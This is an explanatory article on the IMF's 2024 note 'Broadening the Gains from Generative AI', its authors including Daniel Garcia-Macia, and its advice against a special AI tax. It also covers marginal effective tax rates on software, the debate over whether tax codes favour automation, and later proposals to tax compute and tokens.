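# The IMF's 2024 note on taxing AI, capital income and automation, co-written by Daniel Garcia-Macia

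## The note, its authors and the choices it puts to governments

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, may let firms automate much of the work they now pay people to do. That would be a problem for finance ministries in rich countries, which collect far more tax from wages than from profits. In June 2024 seven economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and reviews its members' economic policies, published advice on how to respond in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024). They recommend against a special tax on AI. They want governments to reconsider corporate tax breaks that favour replacing workers, and to tax income from capital more heavily. One of the seven is Daniel Garcia-Macia, who mostly studies innovation and growth.

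### Authorship and status

The paper is a Staff Discussion Note, a format in which IMF employees publish policy analysis. The IMF states on the cover that it publishes these notes "to elicit comments and to encourage debate", and that the views in them are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. Senior IMF officials were nevertheless involved. Vitor Gaspar, then director of the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, authorised the note's release, and the authors thank him and Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, for guidance. Gopinath also discussed the findings in a public talk with a Washington Post columnist, according to a caption in IPS's *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024).

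The note lists its seven authors alphabetically: Fernanda Brollo, Era Dabla-Norris, Ruud de Mooij, Garcia-Macia, Tibor Hanappi, Li Liu and Anh Dinh Minh Nguyen. Business Insider's *A 43-page IMF report on AI warns of 'profound concerns'* (2024) called Brollo the lead author, presumably because her name comes first, but according to a footnote in the note, Dabla-Norris and de Mooij led the work. Brollo did write a separate paper that underlies the note's results on unemployment insurance. No similar evidence links Garcia-Macia to a particular passage, so the note's views on AI taxes and capital taxes can't be attributed to him personally.

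According to his IMF profile, Garcia-Macia received his doctorate from Stanford in 2016, worked in the Fiscal Affairs Department from 2021 to 2024, moved to the Asia and Pacific Department, and became a deputy division chief in the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department in 2026. His best-known research is on the sources of productivity growth. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) used records of all private non-farm businesses in the United States from 1983 to 2013 and concluded that most growth came from established firms, mainly through improvements to existing products. They inferred the large role of established firms from the modest share of jobs in firms less than five years old. The "destruction" in the title refers to better products displacing those of competitors, rather than machines taking over workers' tasks, and the paper does not settle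 any questions about automation.

His work on industrial policy is more closely related to the note. In *Industrial Policies for Innovation*, Garcia-Macia and Sollaci (2024) built a model in which discoveries in one sector help research in others, to study when a government should steer innovation towards chosen sectors. In a short summary, *Should governments use industrial policy to promote innovation?*, Balduino Sollaci and Garcia-Macia (2024) favour doing so where the chosen sectors spread knowledge through the domestic economy and officials are capable enough to keep the money away from politically connected firms. They judge that leading economies, above all China and the United States, support roughly the right sectors but do so too heavily.

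In the 2024 note, the seven economists express a similar doubt about officials. They say it is desirable in theory to favour AI that extends human abilities over AI that replaces them, but doubt that even advanced economies have the administrative capacity to do it. Garcia-Macia had just led the IMF's April 2024 *Fiscal Monitor* chapter on innovation policy, according to the author note to *Industrial Policy Is Not A Magic Cure For Slow Growth*, an article he wrote with Dabla-Norris. His influence, if it shows anywhere, is probably in this doubt about administrative capacity, though that is a guess. The IMF lists no later paper of his on AI or on taxation.

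### Why the split between wages and profits matters for revenue

Economists divide a country's income into labour income, which people earn by working, and capital income, which they earn by owning assets. Capital income includes profits, dividends, interest and capital gains (the rise in an asset's value). The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has fallen steadily in most advanced economies since the 1980s.

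Different taxes apply to the two parts. Social security contributions fall on wages. Personal income tax falls on wages and usually also on the dividends, interest and capital gains that individuals receive. Corporate income tax falls on a company's profit after it deducts its costs, including wages and, usually over several years, the price of its machines and software. In the United States, taxes on labour bring in two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research institute RAND.

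When a firm replaces a worker with software, labour income falls by the worker's wage, and some of that money becomes profit. The resulting loss of tax revenue depends on the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital income. For example, in an economy with an income of 100, workers might receive 60 and owners of capital 40. If the government takes 30 percent of labour income and 20 percent of capital income, a gap about as wide as the one the IMF economists measured in advanced economies, revenue is 18 plus 8, or 26. If the labour share then falls to 50 percent and total income stays the same, revenue is 15 plus 10, or 25. The loss equals the income shifted from labour to capital times the gap between the rates, which here is 10 times 10 percent, or 1.

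In this example, growth of only 4 percent would restore the lost revenue, and the IMF economists expect AI to bring growth. In the milder of their two main simulations, output rises by about 17 percent while the labour share falls by 5 percentage points. At the example's tax rates, that would lift revenue from 26 to almost 30, although revenue as a share of income would slip from 26 to 25.5 percent. The note also cites a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, of a 1 to 2 percent gain in GDP over ten years. With that gain and the same fall in the labour share, revenue would end up about where it began.

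The tax base shrinks in absolute terms only if income shifts a long way towards capital without much growth, or if the shift comes first and the growth later. The second case seems the more likely worry, because people who lose their jobs claim benefits at once and may need retraining. Brollo and colleagues also want more money for education. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, another IMF staff paper, by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), warned of the same combination of eroding labour taxes and rising social spending.

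In many developing economies, by contrast, average tax rates are higher on capital than on labour. The note cites Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz on the danger that automation lets rich countries bring production home from these economies. A country that depends on labour-intensive exports would then lose both the activity and the tax revenue from it.

### Two scenarios and six recommendations

Brollo and colleagues ask governments to prepare for two scenarios of how AI might develop, and assign no probability to either. In "business as usual", AI takes over a range of tasks and new kinds of work appear, as happened with the steam engine and electricity, and the welfare systems of rich countries remain a sound base. In the "highly disruptive" scenario, AI displaces workers quickly, pushes down wages and widens inequality. In the most extreme case, machines could do all cognitive work within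 a fairly short time, and governments might have to share out the gains through unconditional payments.

Their main recommendations are these:

- Do not introduce a special tax on AI.
- Reconsider corporate tax rules that favour assets which replace workers, and also rules, more common in developing economies, that hold such investment back.
- Strengthen taxes on capital income, including corporate profits and capital gains.
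- Widen unemployment insurance, training and social assistance.
- Spend public money on basic research, infrastructure and AI in public services, where private investors do too little.
- Tax the carbon emissions from the electricity that AI servers use.

Only some of this advice holds in both scenarios. For example, a tax break for software that replaces workers does the most harm if disruption is severe, while a tax penalty on it does the most harm if disruption is mild.

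The note's numbers come from a model of an advanced economy with two sectors, in which firms can substitute "automated capital" for workers. In the baseline run, the productivity of that capital rises by 300 percent by 2030 in one of the sectors, and employment there falls by 20 percent over about 15 years. Unemployment rises temporarily because workers need new skills to change sectors, but it ends below its starting level, and wages end about 15 percent higher. The economists chose the size of the productivity increase to fit a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that automation could replace 20 to 30 percent of working time by 2030. It fits only roughly, because McKinsey's figure includes hours saved within jobs that survive, while the model includes only whole jobs.

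Brollo and colleagues simulate a painful transition to a richer economy that still has work for nearly everyone. They also describe a harsher scenario, in which machines do all cognitive work, but they do not simulate it. Their quantitative results are therefore a better guide to a rough transition than to a lasting loss of jobs.

IMF staff have since changed their mild scenario. Barhoumi and colleagues, who include Nguyen and worked under Dabla-Norris's guidance, report on an IMF workshop in December 2025 at which participants explored two five-year paths, both of which assume rapid technical progress. Firms adopt the technology unevenly in the baseline, and broadly and quickly in "runaway diffusion". In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, saw "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, but reported a fall of about 10 percent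 in employers' demand for highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific. Three days earlier, she had warned that AI could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour, as The Irish Times reported in *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026).

### The spending half

About half of the note's policy analysis concerns spending. The economists want unemployment insurance to cover more people, including the self-employed, and to continue when workers change jobs. They suggest that governments consider wage insurance, a temporary top-up for displaced workers who accept lower pay, and they favour training for particular industries. They advise against paying everyone an unconditional benefit for now, since damage to the labour market is not yet widespread and existing safety nets in most rich countries protect people at lower cost. In their simulations, a temporary rise in unemployment benefits,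 triggered by a jump in unemployment, raises welfare more than a permanent rise, which discourages some people from looking for work.

The main historical evidence comes from Brollo (2024), in *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation*. She studied American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, between 2000 and 2007. Firms may install robots because of local conditions that also affect jobs, so she used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of the technology. One more robot per thousand workers lowered average hourly wages by about 0.8 percent and the share of people in work by about 0.6 percentage points, relative to other zones. She then split the states at the median by the generosity of their unemployment insurance, measured as the maximum weekly benefit times the maximum number of weeks.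 Wages fell about two-thirds less in the more generous states, with the difference concentrated among workers without a college degree. Employment fell by about the same amount in both groups of states.

Brollo's explanation is that people with better benefits can wait for a job that suits their skills. This is an inference, because she did not observe the job matches. Another possible explanation is that generous benefits lead the least productive workers to stop looking for work, which would raise the average wage of those who remain. Brollo replies that employment would then have fallen further in the generous states, and it did not. Her reply is fair, but generous states may differ from the others in other ways that protect wages. Her evidence also comes from factory robots in the early 2000s, which are very different from software that does office work, and insurance made less difference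 for better-educated workers, whom generative AI threatens most.

### How the press presented the note

The IMF's launch post, *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024), discussed the safety net first, then the case against an AI tax, then capital income. RTÉ's *IMF calls for stronger social safety net to 'broaden' gains from AI* followed the same order. The News International's *IMF raises concerns about rising inequality caused by AI* opened with the danger to jobs and equality.

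Other outlets emphasized new taxes in their headlines. The Irish Examiner ran *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*, and TechRadar ran *IMF suggests taxing CO2 emissions caused by AI*, though TechRadar's article also reported the IMF's doubts about a special tax on generative AI. The IMF's economists do propose a profits tax in the note, but they mean it for excess profits in general and see no need to aim it at AI companies. The green levy appears only in one footnote and one sentence of the conclusion, and it is not in the launch post. A reader of the headlines could easily have thought that the IMF wanted to tax AI, when its economists had advised against doing so.

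Fitzgerald (2024), in *Countries need to take 'agile approach' in age of AI, IMF says*, also wrongly listed a "global minimum wealth tax" among the proposals. The measure in the note is the global minimum tax on multinational companies, which sets a minimum effective rate of 15 percent on their profits and does not apply to personal wealth. Fitzgerald did report Dabla-Norris's own summary of the tax advice, that countries have room to strengthen existing taxes before adding new ones. The IMF has kept to that position. In November 2026, according to Mann (2026), in *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*, it still proposed no AI tax but warned that AI may shrink taxable income.

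## Measuring whether a tax system favours replacing workers

A government that wants to remove tax breaks for replacing workers first has to find out whether it has any. Tax laws rarely mention automation, and any bias mostly comes from how quickly firms may deduct the cost of different assets from their taxable profit. Firms can deduct wages immediately but usually have to wait for part of the deduction on a machine or a building, and a later deduction is worth less.

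### The marginal effective tax rate

Brollo and colleagues compare assets using the marginal effective tax rate (METR), which measures how much tax raises the return an investment must earn to break even. Suppose shareholders require a return of r, the asset loses a fraction δ of its value each year, and the corporate tax rate is τ. Let z be the present value of all the deductions the firm gets for each dollar it spends. Then z equals 1 if the firm can deduct the whole cost at once (full expensing) and is smaller if it has to wait.

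A dollar of investment really costs the firm 1 − τz, because the deductions save it τz in tax. On that net cost the asset has to earn r + δ, enough to pay the shareholders and make up for the loss of value, and the firm keeps only 1 − τ of whatever the asset earns. The return required before tax, net of depreciation, is therefore

p = (1 − τz)/(1 − τ) × (r + δ) − δ

and the METR is (p − r)/p, the share of that return which exists only because of the tax.

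The table works through an invented case with a tax rate of 25 percent and a required return of 5 percent.

| Asset | Loss of value per year | Deductions | z | p | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 2.5% | Equal parts over 40 years | 0.43 | 6.4% | 22% |
| Software | 30% | Equal parts over 5 years | 0.87 | 6.6% | 24% |
| Software | 30% | Full cost at once | 1 | 5.0% | 0% |

Software faces the higher rate under ordinary deductions, even though the firm gets its money back much sooner, because software wears out much faster. The firm has to keep replacing it and bears the cost of waiting for deductions with each purchase. If deductions matched the true loss of value, the METR would be 25 percent for both assets. Full expensing removes the tax on a break-even investment.

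The IMF economists assume in their figures that shareholders finance the purchase. A firm that borrows can usually deduct the interest too, and that deduction combined with full expensing can push the marginal effective tax rate (METR) below zero.

### Which countries favour software

Brollo and colleagues took METRs for up to 85 economies from the OECD and the German research institute ZEW. They treated purchased software, computer hardware and acquired intellectual property, such as patents and trademarks, as labour-saving assets, and compared the METR for each with the METR for buildings. In the invented case, the METR for software would be about 2 percentage points higher than for buildings with ordinary deductions, and 22 points lower with full expensing.

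Most economies taxed software and hardware more heavily than buildings. The exceptions included the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong. Almost all countries gave intellectual property a tax advantage, probably because governments want to reward innovation that also benefits other firms, but the ZEW data behind this finding cover only 34 countries.

The charge that taxes encourage too much automation fits some rich countries, but many developing countries have the opposite bias, which could slow their adoption of AI. In October 2026, Georgieva urged governments to calibrate their taxes so that they neither excessively favour nor impede automation, though how much is excessive remains an open question.

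The rules have also become more favourable to these assets. The United States introduced full expensing for software and hardware in its 2017 tax law, and Germany took a similar approach in 2021. Among countries that reformed their rules between 2017 and 2022, the median treatment relative to buildings improved by about 0.8 percentage points for software and 3 points for hardware.

These METRs are more reliable than the label "labour-saving" that goes with them. The evidence for the label is strongest for software. Brollo and colleagues cite an estimate by Aum and Shin that the elasticity of substitution between software and labour is 1.7, so when software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 1.7 percent more of it per worker. Computer hardware tends to replace low-skilled workers but makes high-skilled ones more productive. Brollo and colleagues give no estimate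 for acquired intellectual property and suggest only that the elasticity could be similarly high.

Each class also mixes very different goods. A program that answers customers' calls and one that helps engineers design bridges may get the same deduction. The difficulty of telling such programs apart matters even more for a special AI tax. Many firms pay for AI by subscription or by use rather than buying it. They can generally deduct those fees straight away, as they do wages, so the METR for purchased software has little bearing on their choice between AI and workers.

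Buildings are also an arbitrary benchmark. A country that taxes buildings unusually heavily will seem to favour software even if it taxes software normally. More fundamentally, the IMF economists' measure compares software with buildings, while a firm deciding whether to automate a task compares software with a worker.

The METR can also make a modest subsidy look enormous. In the invented case, full expensing cuts the rate on software from 24 percent to zero, but the firm only gets the same deductions earlier. That is worth about $3.40 per $100 of software at an interest rate of 5 percent, and about 70 cents at 1 percent. Even at 5 percent, the yearly cost of using the software, including its loss of value, falls by only about 4 percent. With an elasticity of 1.7, firms would use about 7 percent more software per worker, which is a meaningful but modest change.

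### Taxes on labour and on capital

Brollo and colleagues compare capital with labour using a separate measure, the average tax rate, which divides the taxes paid on each kind of income by the total of that income. They split personal income tax between capital and labour. In the early 1980s, advanced economies taxed labour and capital at similar average rates. By 2018, the rate on labour was almost 10 percentage points higher.

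The causes of this gap differ by country. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Canada, the tax rate on capital fell significantly. In France and Italy it was more stable, and the gap grew mainly because the rate on labour rose. The economists left out property and wealth taxes because they considered these less relevant to decisions to automate, so their figures understate the total tax burden on owners of capital.

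An average tax rate is useful for predicting revenue, but it is a poor measure of how tax affects a firm's next purchase of software. Suppose a firm spends $100 on software that brings in $200 in present value. With full expensing and a 25 percent tax rate, it pays $50 on the receipts and saves $25 through the deduction, so its net tax is a quarter of its $100 gain. The marginal effective tax rate (METR) is zero, however, because an investment that only just breaks even bears no tax. A country can therefore collect plenty of tax from profitable companies without taxing the marginal investment in automation.

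In a box, Brollo and colleagues ask whether corporate tax cuts help to explain the decline of the labour share. They report that in a regression on 42 advanced and emerging economies, a higher corporate tax rate goes with a significantly higher labour share. The results in their annex support this only for the advanced economies, where a 1 percentage point cut in the corporate rate lowers the labour share by 0.10 points. The standard error is 0.06, so the result is significant at the 90 percent level but not at the usual 95 percent. The coefficients for all the countries together (0.02) and for the emerging and developing economies (−0.01) are not distinguishable from zero.

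The box's headline estimate of the fall in the labour share uses the regression coefficients for advanced economies. Between 2005 and 2018, their average corporate tax rate fell by 3.8 points and their average top rate of personal income tax rose by 1.8 points. In the regression, each one-point cut in the corporate rate is associated with a labour share 0.10 points lower, and each one-point rise in the personal rate with a labour share 0.11 points lower. The estimated fall is therefore 3.8 × 0.10 + 1.8 × 0.11, or 0.58 points, about a third of which comes from personal tax.

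Some of the 0.58-point fall in the labour share may not be due to automation. When corporate tax rates fall and personal rates rise, people who own their companies have a reason to take their income as profit instead of salary. The labour share then drops in the statistics although nobody has lost any work. Brollo and colleagues mention this possibility, but their regression can't separate it from automation. Even if automation caused the whole fall, it would be only a little over a tenth of the 5-point fall in their milder AI simulation.

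### The dispute over the American tax code

The best-known attempt to directly compare the tax on software with the tax on the worker it might replace is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020). They combined corporate taxes, depreciation rules and the taxes that shareholders and lenders pay into one effective tax rate on capital, and combined income and payroll taxes into one on labour. The rate on labour was about 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the benefits that people lose when they work. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. More generous depreciation rules accounted for about half of the decline up to the 2010s.

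This could lead to too much automation. For example, if a task costs a firm $100 with a worker and $99 with software, the firm saves $1 by automating it. But about $25 of the $100 was tax, which the government loses unless the worker finds another job, and the worker may also have been earning more than she could elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation", which displaces a worker but adds almost nothing to productivity. Their argument applies only to tasks where the two costs are close. If the software cost $40, automating would be worthwhile under any plausible tax system.

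In their model, a government should put the higher tax on whichever of labour and capital responds less to tax, but should tax labour less than that rule alone would suggest because problems in the labour market already keep employment too low. Using their preferred estimates, they calculated that the best rates are 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4.02 percent and welfare by the equivalent of 0.38 percent of consumption. An automation tax of about 10 percent, with all other taxes unchanged, would raise employment by only 1.14 percent and welfare by 0.09 percent.

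The ranking supports the IMF economists' preference for fixing general taxes over adding a special one. In the model, once the rates on labour and capital are right, there is no further reason to discourage automation. An automation tax helps when a government can't get those rates right. It also raises the labour share more, by 1.93 points against 0.78 for the better general taxes, so a government that cared about the labour share for its own sake might rank the two differently.

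These results depend heavily on how much the supply of capital responds to tax. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed an elasticity of 0.65, meaning that the supply of capital grows by 0.65 percent when the share of the return that owners keep rises by 1 percent. In a comment published with the paper, Eric Zwick cited estimates between 6 and 14 from an earlier study of American investment incentives. Robert Hall suggested in the discussion that with an infinite elasticity the best tax on capital would be around 10 percent, which was already the US rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the best studies found about 0.7, though he admitted the evidence was noisy. Lawrence Katz worried that capital can move abroad, which would also raise the elasticity. It therefore looks fairly safe to say that America taxes labour more than software, but whether it should do the reverse is much less certain.

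Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, rejects the premise that capital is undertaxed. He argues that full expensing is not a subsidy, since firms also deduct wages immediately. He puts the average federal tax on labour at 17 percent and cites estimates for investment that generally fall between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. He also argues that Acemoglu and colleagues get a low figure for capital because they don't properly account for timing, since a firm that deducts more today deducts less later.

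If a firm can deduct spending on both software and wages immediately, corporate tax doesn't favour either one. But workers then pay income and payroll taxes on their wages, while many shareholders pay no further tax. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that in 2018 households and the nonprofits serving them held only 37 percent of American corporate equity directly, and they assume that the rest was in funds and accounts that owe no additional tax.

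The objection about timing is weaker than Michel suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues convert later deductions to present values, just as the METR formula does. Zwick's narrower worry was that they estimated the corporate tax rate from actual revenue, which dips when firms take large early deductions and recovers afterwards. Full expensing should also produce a very low tax rate on new software. Michel thinks governments should not tax the normal return on an investment (the return just sufficient to make it worthwhile), because that amounts to taxing saved wages a second time. His real disagreement with Acemoglu and colleagues is over whether that return should be taxed lightly.

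### What faster deductions did to jobs

Olivier Blanchard complained in the same discussion that the paper had no direct evidence on how taxes affect automation. Other economists, some before that discussion, have studied whether faster deductions reduce employment, which is a closely related question. Most study "bonus depreciation", an American rule from the early 2000s that lets firms deduct an extra part of an asset's cost in the first year.

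Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, compared counties by how many of their workers were in industries that buy long-lived assets, which gain most from early deductions. Between 2002 and 2012, employment was on average 2.1 percent higher in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Earnings per worker did not rise. The extra jobs had all appeared by 2005, although the early deductions set off an even larger wave of investment after 2008. Garrett and colleagues infer that the later investment helped workers less. Their method can't show whether the country gained jobs overall, since some may have moved between counties.

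Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, used census records of individual manufacturing plants. By 2011, the third of plants that benefited most had 7.8 percent more capital and 9.5 percent more employees than the others, relative to where they started. The number of production workers, whom one would expect machines to replace, rose by 11.5 percent. Cheaper equipment lowered the plants' costs, so they expanded and needed more equipment and workers. Average earnings fell by 2.7 percent, which Curtis and colleagues attribute entirely to a larger share of young and less educated employees.

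This is strong evidence against the idea that investment incentives generally destroy jobs, but weaker evidence about AI. Both studies compare firms that buy slowly depreciated assets with firms that don't. The tax code already let firms write off software and computers within a few years, so the results come mostly from other kinds of equipment, which the IMF economists class as complementary to labour.

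Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs*, come closer to the technology in question because they had data on computer investment as well as occupations. When American states adopted a federal incentive for equipment, eligible firms immediately bought more equipment and hired more skilled staff. Within two years they also cut routine-task jobs, and the two effects on employment roughly cancelled out. A ministry that watched only total employment would have missed this shift. If generative AI can also do the work of skilled staff, firms may not make up for the lost jobs with skilled hiring next time.

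### The American law of 2025

The United States ended full expensing, a 100 percent first-year deduction, for most assets bought after 2022 and began phasing the deduction out, but Brollo and colleagues wrote in a footnote that full expensing would expire by 2026. Their ranking used 2022 data, so it overstated the American bias when they published it. The first-year deduction had fallen to 40 percent by 2025, according to *How the One Big Beautiful Bill just made robotics the hottest investment*, a customer guide from the robot maker Standard Bots.

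Congress then restored the full immediate deduction for equipment, with no end date, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025. As Michel notes, the law also allows immediate deductions for research and for manufacturing buildings, while firms must still spread the cost of other buildings over three to four decades. Manufacturing buildings qualify only if construction starts before 2029. The accounting firm Elliott Davis tells clients that they can immediately deduct the cost of AI systems they develop themselves and of the hardware to run them. It also tells them that American tax policy now favours automation over labour.

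The United States has thus done the opposite of what the IMF economists recommended, though their measure would give mixed results. Software now has a large tax advantage over office blocks but none over new factories. Any government trying to equalise its METRs faces the same ambiguity, because it can slow down the deductions for software or speed up those for buildings. Some economists prefer to allow full expensing for everything and tax economic rents instead. That would remove the bias between assets, but only slower deductions for software would make it more expensive to replace a worker.

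## Deciding whether to put a special tax on AI

Brollo and colleagues advise against a special tax on AI. Such a tax would discourage automation, whereas ending a tax break for software would stop the government from encouraging it. But the theory they review is more evenly balanced than their advice suggests, and in their own simulation a temporary automation tax raises welfare if displaced workers have enough trouble finding new work.

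### Production efficiency and its limits

The economists begin with production efficiency, the principle that taxes should not change how firms combine their inputs. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government should follow this principle even when every available tax distorts people's behaviour. Roughly, the government can redistribute income by taxing what people earn and buy, so a tax on one of a firm's inputs only reduces total output. Their proof assumes that markets work well and that the government has a full set of other taxes. The arguments for an AI tax depend on at least one of these assumptions being false.

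Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 a year to do a job that software could do for $90. A 20 percent tax on software would raise its cost to $108, so the firm would keep the worker and the government would collect nothing from the tax. Without the tax, the firm would automate, the worker would earn $100 elsewhere, and there would be an extra $10 a year to share out. On this reasoning, all investments should face the same marginal effective tax rate (METR), with no surcharge for AI or robots.

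The weak point in this example is the assumption that the worker finds a new job quickly. If she spends a year looking, the economy loses $100 of output, and the saving of $10 a year takes ten years to make up for it. Software that cost only $40 would make up for the loss in less than two years. A 20 percent tax would work fairly well in both cases, because the firm would still buy the cheaper software at $48. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar argument against so-so automation.

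Firms have little reason to consider the lost year, because the worker and the unemployment insurance fund bear the cost. Beraja and Zorzi, whom the note cites, add that many displaced workers can't borrow against their future pay. These workers have to cut their spending more in a bad year than they would if they could borrow, and they would give up a lot of later income to have some now. Firms time their investment by ordinary interest rates, so they automate too fast from these workers' point of view. Beraja and Zorzi find that taxing automation can therefore raise efficiency while workers are moving to new jobs, but not in the long run, so a permanent AI tax would need some other justification.

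That justification is usually inequality. A government that can't redistribute enough through ordinary taxes could slow the adoption of machines that compete with low-paid workers, and so keep those workers' wages up. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have studied this idea, as have Costinot and Werning, who put the best tax on robots at between 1 and 3.7 percent of their price. That is a small tax. In the invented software example used earlier to explain the METR, full expensing was worth about $3.40 per $100 of software at an interest rate of 5 percent, so merely withdrawing it would impose a burden near the top of Costinot and Werning's range.

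The inequality argument also applies poorly to generative AI. Robots mostly replace workers in routine, mid-wage jobs, so a robot tax narrows the gap between the middle and the top but widens the gap between the middle and the bottom. Thuemmel finds that the best policy can therefore be either a tax or a subsidy. Generative AI threatens many well-paid office workers, and protecting their wages could easily increase inequality. If AI also makes robots more capable, it will threaten manual jobs too, and the effect on inequality becomes very hard to predict.

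### The simulation

Brollo and colleagues examined the transition argument in their two-sector model. Firms in the model choose between human and automated work by comparing costs. If w is the wage, c is the cost of getting the same work from machines, and k is a constant, then

automated work / human work = k × (w/c)^2.5

The exponent is the elasticity of substitution, and at 2.5 it makes firms very responsive to cost. In the baseline run, the 300 percent rise in the productivity of automated capital cuts c by three-quarters. At unchanged wages, firms would then want 32 times as much automated work for each unit of human work, though they start with very little automated work. A 10 percent tax on automated capital would raise c by 10 percent and lower the ratio of automated to human work by about a fifth.

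Workers in the model can't move to new jobs instantly. An unemployed person has a 45 percent chance of finding work in any quarter, and firms face extra hiring costs, such as retraining. Unemployed people live on benefits, initially set at half their previous wage. The economists raised these benefits during the transition and compared two temporary taxes to fund the increase, one on automated capital and one on wages.

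Over 15 years, the automation tax led to lower unemployment than the wage tax, but also to lower average wages, because it held back productivity. Welfare fell when transition costs were modest but rose when they were large, even if the government placed no value on redistribution.

This is a real argument for an AI tax, but a fairly narrow one. The economists compared the automation tax only with a tax on wages, not with a general tax on capital income, which they recommend elsewhere in the note and which might do better than either. They also assume that unemployed workers have no savings. Brollo and colleagues acknowledge that social protection would matter less if AI displaced older, skilled workers with larger savings, and a tax meant to protect those workers should matter less too. Nor do they define "large" transition costs by any figure a finance ministry could look up, such as an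 unemployment rate or a typical time out of work.

### The practical objections

Brollo and colleagues accept that the case for taxing generative AI is stronger if the disruption is faster and deeper than in past waves of automation. They oppose a tax mainly because they doubt that governments could administer it. Dabla-Norris (2025) makes a similar argument in *AI and Role of Fiscal Policies*, her slides for a talk at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. She writes that taxing automation raises welfare when workers find it costly to adjust, but that AI taxes are difficult to implement.

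The first difficulty is defining what the tax covers. Tax law sorts assets by features such as how long they last, and has no category for things that replace workers. The same program may replace staff in one firm and help them in another. If similar assets faced different rates, firms would relabel them, for example by buying an AI agent as part of an ordinary office software package. AI is also easy to move, so a firm could avoid a national tax by using a model that runs on servers abroad.

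The economists admit that the problem of definition also weakens their advice to reconsider tax breaks for labour-saving assets. But many tax codes already have a category for software, and ending tax breaks for it probably does less damage than adding a special tax on it.

A tax on layoffs would avoid the need to identify AI. The argument for it, which Brollo and colleagues take from Blanchard and Tirole, is that a firm that dismisses a worker leaves other people to pay for her benefits. But firms may hire fewer people if they expect to pay for dismissing them, and productivity may fall. A layoff tax would also miss firms that automate by not replacing people who leave, which is the easiest way to automate an entry-level job.

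### The carbon tax

The IMF economists do support taxing the carbon emissions from AI's electricity use. Georgieva cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use 3 percent of the world's electricity by 2030, and adds that this will be more than Japan uses today. A carbon tax is compatible with production efficiency in a broad sense, because it makes emitters pay for the harm they do to others and can apply to all emitters equally.

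Brollo and colleagues would accept a tax on AI, or on the energy it uses, only as a crude substitute where there is no carbon tax. A flat energy tax would charge a data centre running on solar power as much as one running on coal, so the coal-powered one would have no reason to switch. But a carbon tax would do little to help displaced workers or replace lost payroll taxes, and AI companies could escape most of it by buying clean power.

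### Taxing computing power

Several proposals published since the note try to get around the difficulty of defining AI by taxing something easy to measure. O'Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, considers energy, chips and computing time the most practical targets. He points to the 15 percent fee that the United States imposes on sales of certain AI chips to China, which is technically an export control but works much like a tax on an input.

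Officials can count chips much more easily than they can identify software that replaces workers. Relocation is still a serious problem for a compute tax, because a company can run its models in a country without the tax and sell the results over the internet. The tax also conflicts with production efficiency, because it would fall as heavily on a laboratory's search for new drugs as on a chatbot that replaces a call centre. Korinek (2026), in *Future tax policy*, therefore wants governments to distinguish final AI services from investment in productive capital.

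Falling prices make it hard to set the tax rate. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain frontier models has dropped by more than 99 percent. A fixed charge initially set at 10 percent of the price would now be more than ten times the price. A percentage charge would have fallen with the price, but it would raise less money than before unless people used more than 100 times as much AI.

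### Taxing tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text, often whole words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. AI companies commonly bill for them, so a government could tax the amount billed. If the tax were 10 percent, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to prioritize studying such a tax.

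Irwin and colleagues answer the objection about relocation by taxing the sale. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the model, wherever the servers are, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Cloud companies would check the token counts for the government. If they could not verify a count from outside the model, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would audit the model with access to its internals. The same sentence can produce a different number of tokens in another model or language, so Irwin and colleagues propose a separate rate for each family of models.

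This works only where there is a sale. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computers buys no tokens, and Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models among the problems researchers still have to solve. A tax set as a percentage of the bill would also raise nothing from a free service.

Irwin and colleagues also exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else, to avoid distorting investment. That satisfies production efficiency, but a firm could then replace its accountants with AI agents and pay no token tax. They present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is supposed to remove the incentive to choose machines over workers. But with this exemption, it is an additional sales tax on the AI services that households buy. It could still raise money but would do almost nothing to slow automation.

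Extending the tax to businesses would bring back the original problem. Lawder (2026), in *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue, growth*, reports the IMF's warning that a value-added tax can become a tax on production when businesses don't get full credit for the tax on their inputs. The cost then builds up along the supply chain. A token tax on business use would have the same effect.

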